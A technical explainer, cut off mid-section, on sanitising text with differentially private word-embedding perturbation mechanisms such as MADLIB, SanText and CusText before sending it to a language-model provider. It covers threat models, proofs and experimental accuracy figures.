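# Text sanitisation by perturbing word embeddings before text reaches a language model

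## Who sees the text, and what sanitising it is meant to prevent

Text sanitisation replaces words in a text with random substitutes on the user's own device, before anyone else sees the text. It serves people who want a large language model's help with private material but do not trust the company that runs the model. The best-known versions use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program on the device adds random noise to a word's numbers and then sends the word whose numbers are closest to the result. The provider receives ordinary words, some of which do not fit the context, and does not see the original text.

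In 2024, an assistant at a Dutch family doctor's practice entered patients' data into a program based on ChatGPT. The data ended up on the technology company's servers and could be used to train its software, according to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024). The assistant had gone against the practice's agreements. The Dutch data protection authority warned in a statement published by Privacy-Web that most companies behind chatbots store everything users enter.

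If the practice still wanted the help, it could send a patient's message to a hosted model and ask for a summary, which exposes one message at a time. Or it could ask the provider to adapt a model to the practice's own work, such as sorting incoming messages by urgency. It would then upload a large batch of old messages, each correctly labelled. Li, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services*, designed their system for customers who want an adapted model. These customers expose text twice, first when they upload the training examples and again when they use the model, since every new message also goes to the provider. Users of the system therefore sanitise the text both times.

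### Who might be reading

This literature usually assumes an "honest but curious" provider, a company that runs the service as promised but may study whatever reaches its servers. In *PromptGraph* (2026), a system that swaps sensitive values for placeholders, the provider can see the sanitised prompt, the model's raw response and the public description of the sanitising procedure, but not the original prompt or anything else that stays on the user's device. The provider might still reconstruct the hidden values from the words around them, or work out what kind of sensitive information the text contained without recovering the values. *PromptGraph*'s threat model excludes malware on the user's machine.

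Li and colleagues also consider an eavesdropper on the connection between user and provider. Ordinary web encryption already hides the words, but not the size and timing of the data packets. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much these reveal in *Whisper Leak*. They recorded encrypted traffic from 28 commercial models and trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Sanitising words probably does little against this attack, because the attack detects the topic, which a good substitute is supposed to preserve.

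The provider is the main concern, along with anyone who later gets at the provider's stored copies. Edemacu and Wu (2024) note in *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* that ChatGPT has already leaked users' chat histories through a flaw in an open-source software library.

Deleting names, addresses and numbers before sending text fails when the remaining details identify someone in combination. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, give the classic example. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched supposedly anonymous medical records to named people through voter registration data, using details such as ZIP code, birth date and gender. Free text is even harder to anonymise because a person's choice of words can identify them. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate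 Perturbations*, call filters and ad hoc anonymisation "provably non-private" because nobody can foresee what an attacker already knows. Random replacement is meant to give a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and looks up each token in a table that holds one embedding per token. An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training puts words used in similar ways close together, so "asthma" should lie nearer to "bronchitis" than to "invoice".

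Closeness has an exact meaning. If φ(w) is the embedding of word w, the distance between two words is usually the Euclidean one, the straight line between their points:

$$d(w,w') = \lVert \varphi(w)-\varphi(w')\rVert$$

Feyisetan and colleagues measure the distance between two texts with the same number of words by adding up the distances between the words at each position. The sanitiser can use different embeddings from the provider's. The researchers used GloVe and fastText, two sets of word vectors that anyone can download, and they require the embedding to be independent of the text it protects.

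### Three versions of one inequality

Differential privacy began as a promise to people whose records sit in a database. Take a randomised procedure M, which researchers call a mechanism, and two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. The mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

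The privacy parameter ε limits how much someone can learn from the output about whether a given person's record was in the data. The probabilities of producing that output with and without the record differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10, which is a weak guarantee.

In this original form, one party must hold the raw data and add the noise. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* calls that party the trusted curator. This arrangement needs the least noise for a given ε, and most private training of language models uses it. The party running the training sees the real text and adds noise to the model's updates. The medical practice cannot use this arrangement because it does not trust the party running the training.

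Local differential privacy removes the curator. Each person randomises their own data before sending it, and the inequality now compares any two inputs x and x′ that a person might have had:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]\quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

The right-hand side has the same factor as before, but the inequality must now hold for every possible pair of inputs, not just for databases one record apart. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) illustrates the local form with a survey technique from the 1960s. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and, depending on how it lands, answers truthfully or at random. If the random answer is equally likely to be yes or no, a person whose true answer is yes reports yes three times in four, and one whose true answer is no reports yes one time in four. The ratio of these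 probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single reply is weak evidence about the person, but a thousand replies still give a decent estimate of the total. The randomness does make estimates less accurate. Apple uses a local scheme to estimate which emojis are popular, and NIST notes that the results are useful only for the most popular ones.

A survey question has two answers and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, and there the local form breaks down. Any word must be able to become any other, however unrelated, with a probability that is not negligible. A short calculation shows how bad this gets. Let the vocabulary hold 50,000 words, and suppose the sanitiser leaves each word unchanged with probability at least p. By the inequality, any other word must turn into that word with probability at least p/e^ε. For a given input, the chances of all the possible outputs add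 up to one, so

$$p + 49{,}999\,p\,e^{-\varepsilon}\le 1, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad p\le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+49{,}999}.$$

At ε = 1, a word stays unchanged at most about once in 18,400 draws. Counting near-synonyms as successes hardly helps, because if the vocabulary splits into groups of twenty related words, the sanitiser can guarantee a word from the right group only about once in 920 draws. The practice would therefore be sending its provider random words. Raising ε to 10 allows a word to stay unchanged in up to 31% of draws, but it also raises the factor in the guarantee to 22,000.

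One way round this is to randomise single characters instead of words, since there are far fewer of them. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) does this while keeping the strict local form, then uses a language model to reconstruct the damaged words. The model tends to recover common words but not rare ones, which are more often sensitive. Most work on word replacement has instead loosened the inequality.

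### A guarantee borrowed from maps

The looser version comes from research on location. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, consider a user in Paris who asks an untrusted server for nearby restaurants. Under strict privacy, the user's position could have almost no effect on what the phone reports, so a report from Paris would have to look like one from London, and the server could not recommend anything useful. The user does not need that much protection. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, observe that a person may not mind revealing that they are in Paris rather than New York, but may very much mind revealing that they are at the Moulin Rouge rather than at the office.

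Metric differential privacy builds this into the bound by letting it grow with the distance between the two inputs:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]\quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

Both earlier versions are special cases. In the local form, the distance between any two different inputs is 1, and in the original form, it is the number of people whose data differ between two databases.

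Feyisetan and colleagues applied the idea to words instead of map locations, using embeddings in place of coordinates. Later papers call their mechanism MADLIB. If ε = 1 and two words are half a unit apart, any output is at most about 1.6 times as likely under one word as under the other, so an observer can hardly tell which one the user wrote. For words six units apart, the limit is about 400 times, so an observer may be able to tell them apart. The provider may well learn that a message concerns a lung complaint, but the guarantee is meant to make it hard to tell which one.

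This keeps the text usable but makes the guarantee harder to interpret, because ε now depends on the unit of distance. Andrés and colleagues point out that ε = 0.1 per metre is the same guarantee as ε = 100 per kilometre. Embedding spaces have no natural unit of distance, so the same ε can give strong protection with one set of vectors and weak protection with another. Feyisetan and colleagues state that their ε is generally not comparable with the ε in standard local differential privacy, and that they do not claim the classical guarantee.

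Mattern and colleagues are harsher, arguing that the metric form relaxes the guarantee without improving on the local one, and hides how protection weakens as texts get longer. If a mechanism treats each word separately under the strict local form, the bound for a text of n words is e^(nε), which is enormous even for a short letter. Under the metric form, ε stays fixed, but the distance between two texts is a sum over their words and so grows with length. Protection weakens just as much, but fewer readers notice. They also note that the guarantee covers only texts of equal length. A twelve-word output reveals that the input had twelve words, however much noise is added to the words. Both criticisms seem right, and they are a reason to be suspicious of an ε quoted for whole messages.

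### What the provider can do afterwards

Once the text has left the device, nothing that anyone computes from the sanitised version alone can weaken the differential privacy guarantee. Formally, if M satisfies the inequality, then so does f(M(x)) for any procedure f that does not access x again. Edemacu and Wu state this post-processing property for standard differential privacy, and *Directional Privacy for Deep Learning* (2022) confirms that the metric form has it too. The bound therefore stays the same if the provider stores the sanitised messages, trains on them or has them stolen, or if someone analyses them with a much stronger model five years after the practice sent them.

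The bound limits how much the output can add to what an attacker knows, but the attacker may still guess correctly. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who already knows that someone is at an airport, but not which one. Any reported location accurate enough to find a restaurant reveals the city, which identifies the airport. Similarly, the rest of a message may leave only a few candidates for a hidden word. If those candidates lie far apart in the embedding space, a rough indication of the word's position is enough to pick the right one.

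The other gap is repetition, because the two values of ε add up when a user sanitises the same text twice with fresh noise. A practice that sanitises a message for training, and later sanitises it again to get an answer, hands over two independently noised copies. Reusing the first sanitised copy would not increase ε, by the post-processing property.

### Prompt tuning

How the provider uses uploaded examples depends on how it adapts its model. The traditional way is to train the whole model further, which changes all of its weights and produces a separate copy for each task. Prompt tuning keeps the weights frozen. Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* starts with a written prompt, such as the question "Is the following movie review positive or negative?" placed in front of each review to be sorted. Prompt tuning replaces the question with a few vectors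 that have the same form as token embeddings but need not match any word. The training examples determine the values of these vectors.

Prompt tuning leaves far fewer numbers to train and store than full training does. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), a five-vector prompt for a model of 11 billion parameters has 20,480 numbers. Prompt tuning matched full training at that size on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but fell behind it on smaller models. A provider with thousands of customers can keep one frozen model and store a small prompt for each. Li and colleagues assume prompt tuning to keep their description simple, and note that other methods that train only a small number of parameters would also work. The choice of method doesn't affect the practice's privacy at the moment of upload, because the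 provider needs the training messages on its own servers either way.

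## The basic procedure of adding noise to an embedding and taking the nearest word

MADLIB, the mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues, replaces the words of a text one at a time. Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan (2021), in *TEM*, took the name from Amazon Science's *Preserving privacy in analyses of textual data*, which compared the mechanism to Mad Libs, a game of swapping words in a sentence for other words. Fernandes, Dras and McIver (2018) had already described almost the same procedure in *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing*. They wanted to disguise who wrote a text, and they discarded its word order, whereas MADLIB puts each replacement where the original word stood.

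Feyisetan and colleagues had in mind a company that users trust to collect their words and sanitise them before its analysts see them. But the procedure doesn't depend on who runs it, and *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (Qu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) moved it onto the user's own device.

The program needs a text, a value of ε, and a vocabulary in which every word w has an embedding φ(w) with n dimensions. For each word in the text, it then does the following:

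1. Look up the embedding φ(w).
2. Draw a random noise vector z, with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), and add it to get the noisy point φ(w) + z.
3. Search the vocabulary for the word whose embedding is nearest to the noisy point.
4. Write that word in the same position in the output.

Step 3 matters more for words than for locations, although Andrés and colleagues also move each noisy location to the closest point on a discrete map. Amazon Science notes that a noisy location is already a place on the earth's surface, while a noisy embedding is probably not the embedding of any word. Sometimes the nearest word is the one the user wrote, so that word is sent unchanged.

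The search for the nearest word is also the slow part. With a vocabulary of 400,000 words in 300 dimensions, it requires comparing 120 million pairs of coordinates for every word of the message. Fernandes and colleagues kept their test sets small for this reason. Qu and colleagues are less concerned, because a vocabulary usually fits in memory and machine-learning chips do this arithmetic quickly.

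The four steps don't cover a word that is missing from the vocabulary, such as an unusual surname. The programmer has to decide how to handle it, and letting it through unchanged would send the provider the kind of word the user most wants to hide. Vocabularies made of word pieces mostly avoid this problem, because the software can split a rare name into pieces that have embeddings.

### Drawing the noise

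The density in step 2 depends only on the length of z, so the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. The density is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the length increases by 1/ε. Programs draw the direction and the length separately.

For the direction, the program draws n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its own length. This gives a point on the unit sphere, with every point equally likely. The length r comes from a Gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε:

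$$f(r)=\frac{\varepsilon^{n}}{\Gamma(n)}\,r^{\,n-1}e^{-\varepsilon r}$$

The noise vector is the direction multiplied by r.

The factor e^(−εr) is the density required in step 2. The other factor, r^(n−1), appears because the points at distance r from the origin form a sphere whose surface area grows in proportion to r^(n−1). Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, explain the Gamma distribution this way, and Fernandes and colleagues prove it by changing to spherical coordinates. The surface grows in proportion to r in two dimensions but to r^299 in 300 dimensions, which greatly affects the noise.

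The average length of the noise is n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions, and the standard deviation is √n/ε. With 300 dimensions and ε = 10, the average is 30, and about two thirds of draws have lengths between 28.3 and 31.7. Noise near zero practically never occurs, even though zero is the single most likely point. Since the length is almost the same every time, nearly all the randomness is in the direction.

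Andrés and colleagues warn that, on a map, the shortcut of adding ordinary Laplace noise (the standard noise for a single number) to each coordinate independently produces a different distribution with worse privacy properties. Its guarantee is based on the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the differences along each coordinate. In 300 dimensions, that distance can be up to 17 times the straight-line distance, which loosens the bound by up to the same factor.

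### One word by hand

In a small example, the vocabulary has four words embedded in two dimensions, and ε = 2. The user writes "doctor", whose embedding is at the origin. If the program draws a noise length of 1.1 and the direction (0.8, 0.6), the noise vector is (0.88, 0.66). Adding this to the origin gives the noisy point, which is also (0.88, 0.66).

| Word | Embedding | Distance from the noisy point | Distance from "doctor" | Limit on the factor between this word and "doctor" |
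|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | (0, 0) | 1.10 | 0 | 1 |
| nurse | (1, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 7.4 |
| surgeon | (0, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| river | (6, 5) | 6.71 | 7.81 | 6.1 million |

The nearest word is "nurse", so the provider receives that instead of "doctor". This noise draw was ordinary, since the average length here is 1 and about a third of draws are longer than 1.1. Over many draws, "doctor" stays "doctor" about 56% of the time, becomes "surgeon" 24% of the time and becomes "nurse" 20% of the time. It becomes "river" fewer than three times in 10,000.

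The last column of the table gives the privacy guarantee, e^(εd). Between "doctor" and "nurse" it is e², or about 7.4, so no output can be more than about 7.4 times as likely for one input as for the other. The actual ratio is often smaller. A user who wrote "nurse" would get "nurse" back about 71% of the time, against 20% for a user who wrote "doctor", a ratio of about 3.5. If the provider had thought the two words equally likely beforehand, seeing "nurse" would raise its estimate that the user wrote "nurse" from 50% to about 78%. The guarantee caps that estimate at about 88%, whichever word comes out.

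For "doctor" and "river", the limit is about 6 million, which is too high to give much protection. The mechanism almost always leaves "river" unchanged, so a provider that receives "river" can practically rule out "doctor" as the original word. The mechanism hides which medical job the user mentioned but barely hides that it was a medical job. It therefore suits messages in which the sensitive information is the choice between neighbouring words rather than the topic itself.

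### Why the guarantee holds

The proof by Feyisetan and colleagues starts from the search for the nearest word. For each possible output word v, let C_v be the set of all points that lie closer to φ(v) than to the embedding of any other word. In the example, the region for "nurse" begins at the line halfway between "nurse" and "doctor", and similar lines separate it from "surgeon" and "river". The mechanism M outputs v exactly when the noisy point lands in C_v. (Ties have probability zero.) The probability of that is the noise density, centred on the word the user wrote, added up over the region:

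$$\Pr[M(w)=v]=c\int_{C_v}e^{-\varepsilon\lVert z-\varphi(w)\rVert}\,dz$$

Here z is the noisy point, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This constant is the same for every w because the program draws the same kind of noise for each word.

Now compare w with some other word w′ that the user might have written. By the triangle inequality, going from z to φ(w′) directly is never longer than going by way of φ(w):

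$$\lVert z-\varphi(w')\rVert\le\lVert z-\varphi(w)\rVert+d(w,w')$$

Multiplying by −ε, rearranging and taking exponentials gives, at every point z,

$$e^{-\varepsilon\lVert z-\varphi(w)\rVert}\le e^{\varepsilon d(w,w')}\,e^{-\varepsilon\lVert z-\varphi(w')\rVert}$$

Because this inequality holds at every point, it also holds when both sides are integrated over C_v. The left side becomes the probability that w turns into v, and the right side becomes e^(εd(w,w′)) times the probability that w′ turns into v, which gives the guarantee for one word. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the regions, so it works for any vocabulary.

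For a longer text, the program treats each word independently, so the probability of a whole output is the product of its words' probabilities. The limits for each position also multiply, which gives a total limit of e to the power ε times the sum of the distances at each position. Two messages that differ only in "doctor" and "nurse" still have a limit of 7.4, however long they are, because every other position contributes a factor of 1.

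Protection is weaker for a word that occurs several times, because each noisy copy gives an independent clue to the same word. Andrés and colleagues make this point about reporting several locations when two of them may be the same place. If a message contains "doctor" five times and the alternative has "nurse" in all five places, the limit rises from 7.4 to e¹⁰, about 22,000. A patient's surname repeated throughout a letter is less protected for the same reason.

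The guarantee also requires the embeddings to be independent of the text because, as Carvalho and colleagues point out, the nearest-word search uses the table of embeddings without any privacy protection. If the medical practice trained its embeddings on its own patients' messages, the choice of nearest word would depend on those messages through the table, and the guarantee would not cover that leak.

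### Very small and very large ε

As ε approaches zero, the noise vector becomes so long that the starting word no longer affects the result. Every input then produces the same distribution of outputs, so the provider learns nothing about the original words, but the text is useless. Feyisetan and colleagues note that this distribution is not uniform. In the example, the distances between the four words become negligible compared with the noise, and only the direction of the noise decides which word is nearest. Because "river" lies apart from the other three, it is nearest for 47% of directions, against 25% for "doctor", 15% for "surgeon" and 13% for "nurse". Almost half of any text in this vocabulary would therefore come out as "river".

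As ε grows without limit, the noise shrinks to zero and the procedure returns every word unchanged, which gives no privacy. At any finite, positive ε, the procedure can output any word in the vocabulary, though some are very unlikely. Raising ε reduces the chance of choosing distant words much faster than the chance of choosing close ones.

### Sending the word or sending the noisy vector

The program could also stop after step 2 and send the noisy vector itself, which the provider would feed into the model in place of a token's embedding. Qu and colleagues tested both designs. They call this one token representation privatisation and the nearest-word version text-to-text privatisation.

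The noisy vector satisfies the privacy inequality by the triangle inequality alone. The search for the nearest word uses only that vector and a public table of embeddings, so it is post-processing, and the chosen word keeps the vector's guarantee. Fernandes and colleagues prove the privacy of their mechanism this way, which is shorter than working through the region of vectors nearest each word.

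A provider can learn more from the vector than from the word, even though the guarantee is the same for both. Anyone who has the vector can carry out step 3 to find the word, but nobody can recover the vector from the word. In the example, the vector (2, 0) is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under "nurse" as under "doctor", which is the most the guarantee allows. If the provider receives only the word "nurse", the ratio is 3.5. Some vectors are weaker evidence than the word, such as (0.88, 0.66), where the ratio is only 2.4. On the whole, though, the provider can only learn more from the vector, so a cautious user has some reason to prefer sending words.

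The practical differences between sending words and sending vectors are larger. Words fit any service that accepts text, including an ordinary chat window, and the user can read them before they are sent. Vectors work only if the provider accepts them and the user's device holds a copy of the model's embedding table. Qu and colleagues' design also requires the provider to keep that table frozen while training the rest of the model. In return, vectors give the model detail it might use, since a point between "nurse" and "surgeon" carries more information than either word. Qu and colleagues found that this helped only under heavy noise and after extra training to prepare the model for it. The medical practice wants to use a hosted model as it is, so words are its only practical option.

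### One sentence at six noise levels

Qu and colleagues worked with BERT, an early language model from Google whose token embeddings have 768 dimensions. They show what the sentence "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" becomes at six settings of the privacy parameter, which they write as η. In the table, the average noise length is 768 divided by η, and a leading hyphen marks a token that continues a word.

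| η | Average noise length | Output | Tokens unchanged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.4 | -ori backward og wanda big disposal -pose lou -bular | 0 |
| 75 | 10.2 | 410 truth go mole gone will strike y gifford | 2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | fine abused are primitive it will slaughter us nerve | 3 |
| 125 | 6.1 | measure emotions : shield and relation strike nearly nerve | 4 |
| 150 | 5.1 | the caleb are kill and will strike circle nerve | 6 |
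| 175 | 4.4 | the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve | 9 |

The sentence was completely lost at a setting of 50 and unchanged at 175. At 100, "raw" became "primitive" and "strike" became "slaughter", which is roughly the kind of replacement the method is meant to produce. At 150 there was less noise and more of the words stayed the same, but the replacements were no closer in meaning, with "emotions" becoming "caleb" and "raw" becoming "kill".

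One sentence proves little, so Qu and colleagues also ran each word of the example sentence through the mechanism 1,000 times at η = 100. For "emotions", the mechanism returned the original word in 14% of the draws and produced 825 different words in all. The remaining draws, about 860, were spread over 824 other words, so hardly any replacement can have come up more than once or twice. The most frequent replacements included related words such as "emotion", "emotionally", "hormones" and "moods", but each came up in very few draws, and most of the time the output was a word from the long tail.

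### Unchanged or unrelated

Asghar and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They took 5,000 random words and counted how often the mechanism returned the original word, one of its 100 nearest neighbours, or anything else. It mostly returned the original word when there was little noise and distant words when there was a lot. The close neighbours, which are supposed to make the method useful, seldom appeared at any setting. Feyisetan and colleagues give more favourable examples, such as "hockey" turning into "lacrosse" or "goaltender", but a few examples can't show how often such replacements occur.

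Even long noise can leave the original token nearest, because in a space with many dimensions only a small part of the noise usually points towards any one neighbour. The noisy point is closer to a neighbour than to the original only if the noise carries it more than halfway towards that neighbour. At η = 175 in BERT's embedding space, the average noise is more than twice as long as the average distance between tokens, yet the nearest token was still the original for about 95% of the tokens in a set of film reviews. Asghar and colleagues prove that the part of the noise in any given direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(n+1)/η, where n is the number of dimensions. For BERT at η = 175, this standard deviation is only 0.16, while the average length of the noise is 4.4.

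The same formula explains why near neighbours rarely appear as replacements. In the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors that Asghar and colleagues measured, half the distance from a word to its nearest neighbour averages 2.9. At ε = 10, the noise in that neighbour's direction has a standard deviation of 1.7, so with average distances the noisy vector is closer to the original word than to its nearest neighbour about 95% of the time. But it is closer to the nearest neighbour than to the second nearest only about 56% of the time, and closer to the nearest than to the 101st only about 72% of the time. When the noise is strong enough to replace a word, the nearest neighbour therefore has only a small advantage over any one of the more distant words, and the vocabulary contains 400,000 words.

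Asghar and colleagues compare the procedure to hiding which American state someone lives in by moving their position at random and reporting the nearest state. Someone in Kansas is likely to end up in a neighbouring state, but someone in Hawaii ends up in the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. Carvalho and colleagues had already criticised MADLIB for adding the same amount of noise in crowded and sparse parts of the embedding space, which suggests that the problem is limited to a few isolated words. Asghar and colleagues found that in hundreds of dimensions almost every word is isolated in this way, so the nearest word after adding noise is usually the original one.

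Asghar and colleagues also ran the mechanism on a short invented patient record, using 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and ε = 10. Maria Gonzalez, who "was diagnosed with depression on March 5, 2023", became Maria Carvalho, who "was diagnosed with evanston on 8 4, 2028". The first name stayed the same, as did "patient", "clinic", "medication", "therapy" and the digits of the house number. They then asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, and it wrote that Maria "was diagnosed in Evanston". It also added that her treatment included cognitive therapy, a standard treatment for depression that neither the original nor the sanitised record had mentioned.

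## Other ways to draw the replacement word

MADLIB's slow search and its shortage of close substitutes both come from adding noise to a long vector. *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the noisy vector. Its mechanism, SanText, uses the embeddings only to measure the distance between words, then draws the replacement directly from the vocabulary, with closer words more likely to be chosen.

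### SanText

If the user writes w, SanText outputs the word v with probability

$$\Pr[M(w)=v]=\frac{e^{-\varepsilon d(w,v)/2}}{\sum_{u}e^{-\varepsilon d(w,u)/2}}$$

The sum runs over every word u in the vocabulary, including w itself, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose ε = 2 and the vocabulary has four words, at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the word the user wrote. Their weights are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, which add up to 1.55. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the original word stays unchanged about two times in three.

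The exponent has a factor of one half because changing the input affects both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. By the triangle inequality, replacing the input word w with w′ changes each distance in the formula by at most d(w,w′). The numerator and denominator therefore each change by a factor of at most e^(εd(w,w′)/2). Together, these changes alter the probability of drawing any given replacement by a factor of at most e^(εd(w,w′)), as the metric guarantee requires.

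SanText is also much faster because the program can calculate each word's replacement probabilities once, store them in a table and look them up afterwards. Yue and colleagues sanitised SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, in about 2 minutes with SanText, compared with 117 minutes for MADLIB on the same machine.

When BERT was trained and tested on the sanitised sentences, its accuracy at ε = 1, 2 and 3 was 51%, 51% and 53% with MADLIB, and 51%, 58% and 84% with SanText. Its accuracy with the original text was 93%, and guessing gives 50%.

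The size of the vocabulary explains the sudden rise. Each unrelated word has a tiny chance of being drawn, but there are thousands of them. Yue and colleagues' vocabulary for SST-2 had 14,730 words. If every other word lay six units from the original, which is roughly the average distance to a nearest neighbour in 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, the original would be drawn 0.14% of the time at ε = 1, 2.7% at ε = 2 and 35% at ε = 3. SanText therefore removes MADLIB's noise but keeps its pattern of leaving words unchanged or replacing them with unrelated ones, and much of SanText's accuracy at ε = 3 probably comes from the words it left unchanged.

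Comparing the two mechanisms at the same ε also makes SanText look better than it is, because MADLIB hides much more even though both satisfy the same inequality. For two words six units apart, with ε = 3 and 300 dimensions, the guarantee allows an output to be 66 million times as likely under one word as under the other. MADLIB stays far below that limit because its noise is so large that a typical noisy point is less than twice as likely under the right word. With SanText, any given word is roughly 8,100 times as likely to have come from itself as from a word six units away.

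### CusText

In *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022) blamed SanText's low accuracy at small ε on the thousands of unrelated words that could replace each word. Their mechanism, CusText, limits each word to a short list of possible replacements.

To build the lists, the program picks any word that has no list yet and finds the K − 1 most similar words that also have none. These K words form a group, and each can turn into any member of the group but no other word. The program repeats this until fewer than K words remain, which form the last group. Chen and colleagues mostly used K = 20, which divides their vocabulary of 65,713 words into about 3,300 groups.

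Within a group, CusText gives each possible output v a score s(w,v) for how similar it is to w, rescaled so that scores differ by at most 1. It then draws v with probability

$$\Pr[M(w)=v]=\frac{e^{\varepsilon s(w,v)/2}}{\sum_{u\in\text{group}}e^{\varepsilon s(w,u)/2}}$$

The proof works as it did for SanText, except that the limit on the scores replaces the triangle inequality. It establishes ordinary ε-differential privacy between any two words in the same group. Because the proof doesn't need the triangle inequality, CusText can use any measure of similarity, including cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of length. Chen and colleagues got better results from cosine similarity on Counter-Fitting vectors, which represent synonyms better than GloVe does.

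With twenty words in a group, the original word is drawn between 5% and 8% of the time at ε = 1, and at most 19% of the time at ε = 3. So most words change, but every replacement comes from the same small group. This explains why accuracy on SST-2 hardly depended on ε. It was 70%, 72% and 70% at ε = 1, 2 and 3, against 90.5% on the original text.

The guarantee does not cover two words in different groups. CusText never replaces "doctor" with a word from the group that contains "river", so a provider that sees any word from the "doctor" group knows that the user did not write "river". The threat model treats the mechanism, including its groups, as public, so the provider can always narrow each word down to 20 candidates, however small ε is. If the practice's patient mentions an antidepressant and the group consists of antidepressants, CusText hides which drug it was but reveals that the patient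 takes one.

Some groups are also less well matched than others, because a word that the program reaches late has to share a group with whatever words are left. Chen and colleagues found that "she" and "alice" had poor matches. In their experiments, words missing from the vocabulary, other than numbers, stayed unchanged. These would include many unusual surnames.

Chen and colleagues reported that SanText reached only about 50% accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 1 to 3, below the 84% that Yue and colleagues found at ε = 3. The main reason is that Chen and colleagues divided SanText's ε by the largest distance between any two words, so that it would satisfy the ordinary guarantee across the whole vocabulary. CusText had to satisfy that guarantee only within groups of 20 words, so the comparison favoured CusText.

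Without the rescaling, SanText reached 80% in their tests at ε = 3, but an observer needed at most four sanitised copies to identify each of four test words. CusText reached 82% at ε = 8, where the observer needed five to eight copies. CusText still did better, but its advantage was much smaller than in the rescaled figures.

### The Mahalanobis mechanism

Some researchers still added noise to the word's vector but used a different kind of noise. Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* because MADLIB tends to leave words in sparse parts of the embedding space unchanged, even when the noise is large. These are often rare words that could identify someone.

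A vocabulary spreads out more in some directions than in others, which MADLIB's noise ignores. The Mahalanobis mechanism stretches the noise along the directions in which the words are most spread out and shrinks it along the others. The program draws an ordinary MADLIB noise vector and multiplies it by the square root of the matrix λΣ + (1 − λ)I. Here Σ describes how the word vectors vary, I is the identity matrix, and λ runs from 0, which gives MADLIB, to 1, which gives the full stretch. Xu and colleagues scale Σ so that the noise keeps the same average squared length. The density of the noise is proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖) as before, but with a different measure of length:

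$$\lVert z\rVert_{RM}=\sqrt{z^{\top}\{\lambda\Sigma+(1-\lambda)I\}^{-1}z}$$

The guarantee also uses this new length. At the same ε, two words get more protection than under MADLIB if they differ along a stretched direction, and less if they differ along a shrunken one.

Xu and colleagues ran 28,596 words through each mechanism 100 times. With GloVe vectors and ε = 10, MADLIB left the word unchanged in 65% of draws, compared with 25% with the full stretch. The average number of different outputs per word rose from 29 to 67.

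But a user could get almost the same figures by keeping MADLIB and halving ε. At ε = 5, MADLIB left 24% of draws unchanged and produced 73 different outputs. The mechanism was meant to reduce the unevenness between words, but this was also similar. The standard deviation was 11 percentage points for MADLIB at ε = 5 and 10 for the full stretch at ε = 10. This may be because one matrix describes the whole vocabulary, so it can't help a word that is isolated in some other direction. Xu and colleagues suggest calculating a separate matrix for each word's neighbourhood, but leave that for later work.

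They also found that, at a given ε, the stretched noise did not reduce accuracy in classifying disaster tweets or spam messages. The spam test is weak evidence, because the classifier caught at least about 95% of spam at every noise level they tried.

### The Vickrey mechanism

Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On a Utilitarian Approach to Privacy Preserving Text Generation*, tried to leave fewer words unchanged by sometimes choosing the second-nearest word instead of the nearest. They named the mechanism after the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

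The program adds noise as MADLIB does and finds the two words nearest to the noisy point, at distances d₁ and d₂. It outputs the nearest with probability

$$p=\frac{(1-t)\,d_2}{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}$$

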